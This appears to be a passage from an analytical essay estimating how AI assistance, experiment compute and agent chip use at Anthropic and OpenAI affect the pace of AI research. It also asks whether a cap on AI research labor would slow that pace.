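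Greenblatt's formula connects the growth in labor to METR's result. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software, so software progress would have to speed up about 2.4-fold for overall progress to speed up 1.9-fold. Without extra experiment compute, this takes about 4.7 times the labor. If experiment compute rises in proportion to labor, as Tadepalli supposes, it takes only 2.4 times the labor. That is close to Kwa's figure of 2.5, which fits Tadepalli's explanation.

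But the first figure fits a different reading of the polls. When staff reported a fourfold gain this spring, Greenblatt guessed that the true gain was about 1.55-fold, measured as the equivalent of employees working faster. Discounting October's twelvefold figure in the same proportion gives about 4.7, which fits the first figure without assuming any extra compute. Neither match is strong evidence, because Kwa's estimate comes from the second quarter and the October poll from the end of the period. Together, the matches show that the published figures fit a large increase in experiment compute about as well as they fit no increase.

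Anthropic seems to have overestimated how much a lack of compute would limit it. In April, it wrote in its documentation for Mythos Preview that AI assistance would have to become about ten times as useful before it doubled the overall pace of progress. Greenblatt took this to mean a gain of about 40-fold, and thought a gain of roughly fivefold would be enough. If the weights are equal and software accounts for two-thirds of progress, Anthropic's figure corresponds to a σ of about 0.6.

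By October, METR thought progress had roughly doubled, and staff were reporting a gain of 12. This is some evidence against such a low σ if the polls measured the same thing both times and AI caused most of the doubling. Faster growth in experiment compute could also explain why Anthropic's forecast was wrong.

### OpenAI's agents and its chips

OpenAI's figures are more useful for judging how many chips automated labor takes. Its coding agents' share of research compute grew 100-fold, so that share was at most 1% at the beginning of the year.

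If the agents' share of compute rose from 0.2% to 20%, experiments would lose about a fifth of their compute. By Greenblatt's formula, this would slow software progress by about 10%, and the agents would have to increase useful labor by about 20% to make up for it. OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. At that ratio, if an agent-workday produced even a tenth as much useful labor as a human workday, the agents would add 31% to the labor, more than enough to make up for the lost compute.

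Judging by the same numbers, OpenAI could not offset much of a labor cap by moving chips. If the agents stopped and all their compute went to experiments, experiment compute would rise by a quarter, and software progress would rise by about 11% compared with the same laboratory without agents. This would make up for only a small part of a large loss of labor. The balance could change as agents take over more of the work. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, and a workforce of such researchers might use a much larger share of its chips.

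### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Before METR published its assessment, two analyses had found the feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, but by very different margins. Naam found it too weak by a factor of five to ten. In Cunningham and colleagues' analysis, the gain in research productivity was 9% per index point and the required gain was 15%, a shortfall of only about 1.7 times on a simple comparison.

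METR's findings count most strongly against the idea that progress at the leading laboratories was still following its old trend. They are consistent with both estimates of the loop, because other inputs to research grew alongside AI. Suppose a laboratory's models gain ten points on the index. At 9% per point, AI makes research about 2.4 times as productive. If the 15% threshold reflects how fast improvements get harder to find, research would have to become about four times as productive to keep progress at the same speed. With people and chips held fixed, progress would slow by about two-fifths. Its speed could still double if more chips, more staff and other improvements multiplied the laboratory's output by another 3.4.

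The 9% estimate may already be out of date because, if the polls are right about the direction, the models Anthropic trained between July and October made its researchers even more productive. If the figure has passed 15%, progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people, and a labor cap might prevent that. METR's published numbers can't show whether the figure has passed 15%, because they don't separate AI's effect on research from the effect of growth in experiment compute.

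METR wrote of a significant risk that further progress would bring even faster acceleration, but added that it might have missed important bottlenecks. Thezvi went further, writing that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. That extrapolation assumes that Anthropic's supply of chips will keep up with its researchers' demand for experiments, which METR considered likely but not certain for the next 12 months.

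A cap on AI research labor would not slow the growth in compute. Kwa's July note for METR gives an example in which compute grows eightfold over two years while AI makes researchers 3.5 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, software research speeds up about 5.1-fold, before accounting for improvements getting harder to find. The productivity gain contributes a factor of 2 and the extra compute a factor of about 2.5. A cap that prevented the entire productivity gain would therefore halve that speedup, but a laboratory with eight times the compute would still do research about 2.5 times as fast as before.
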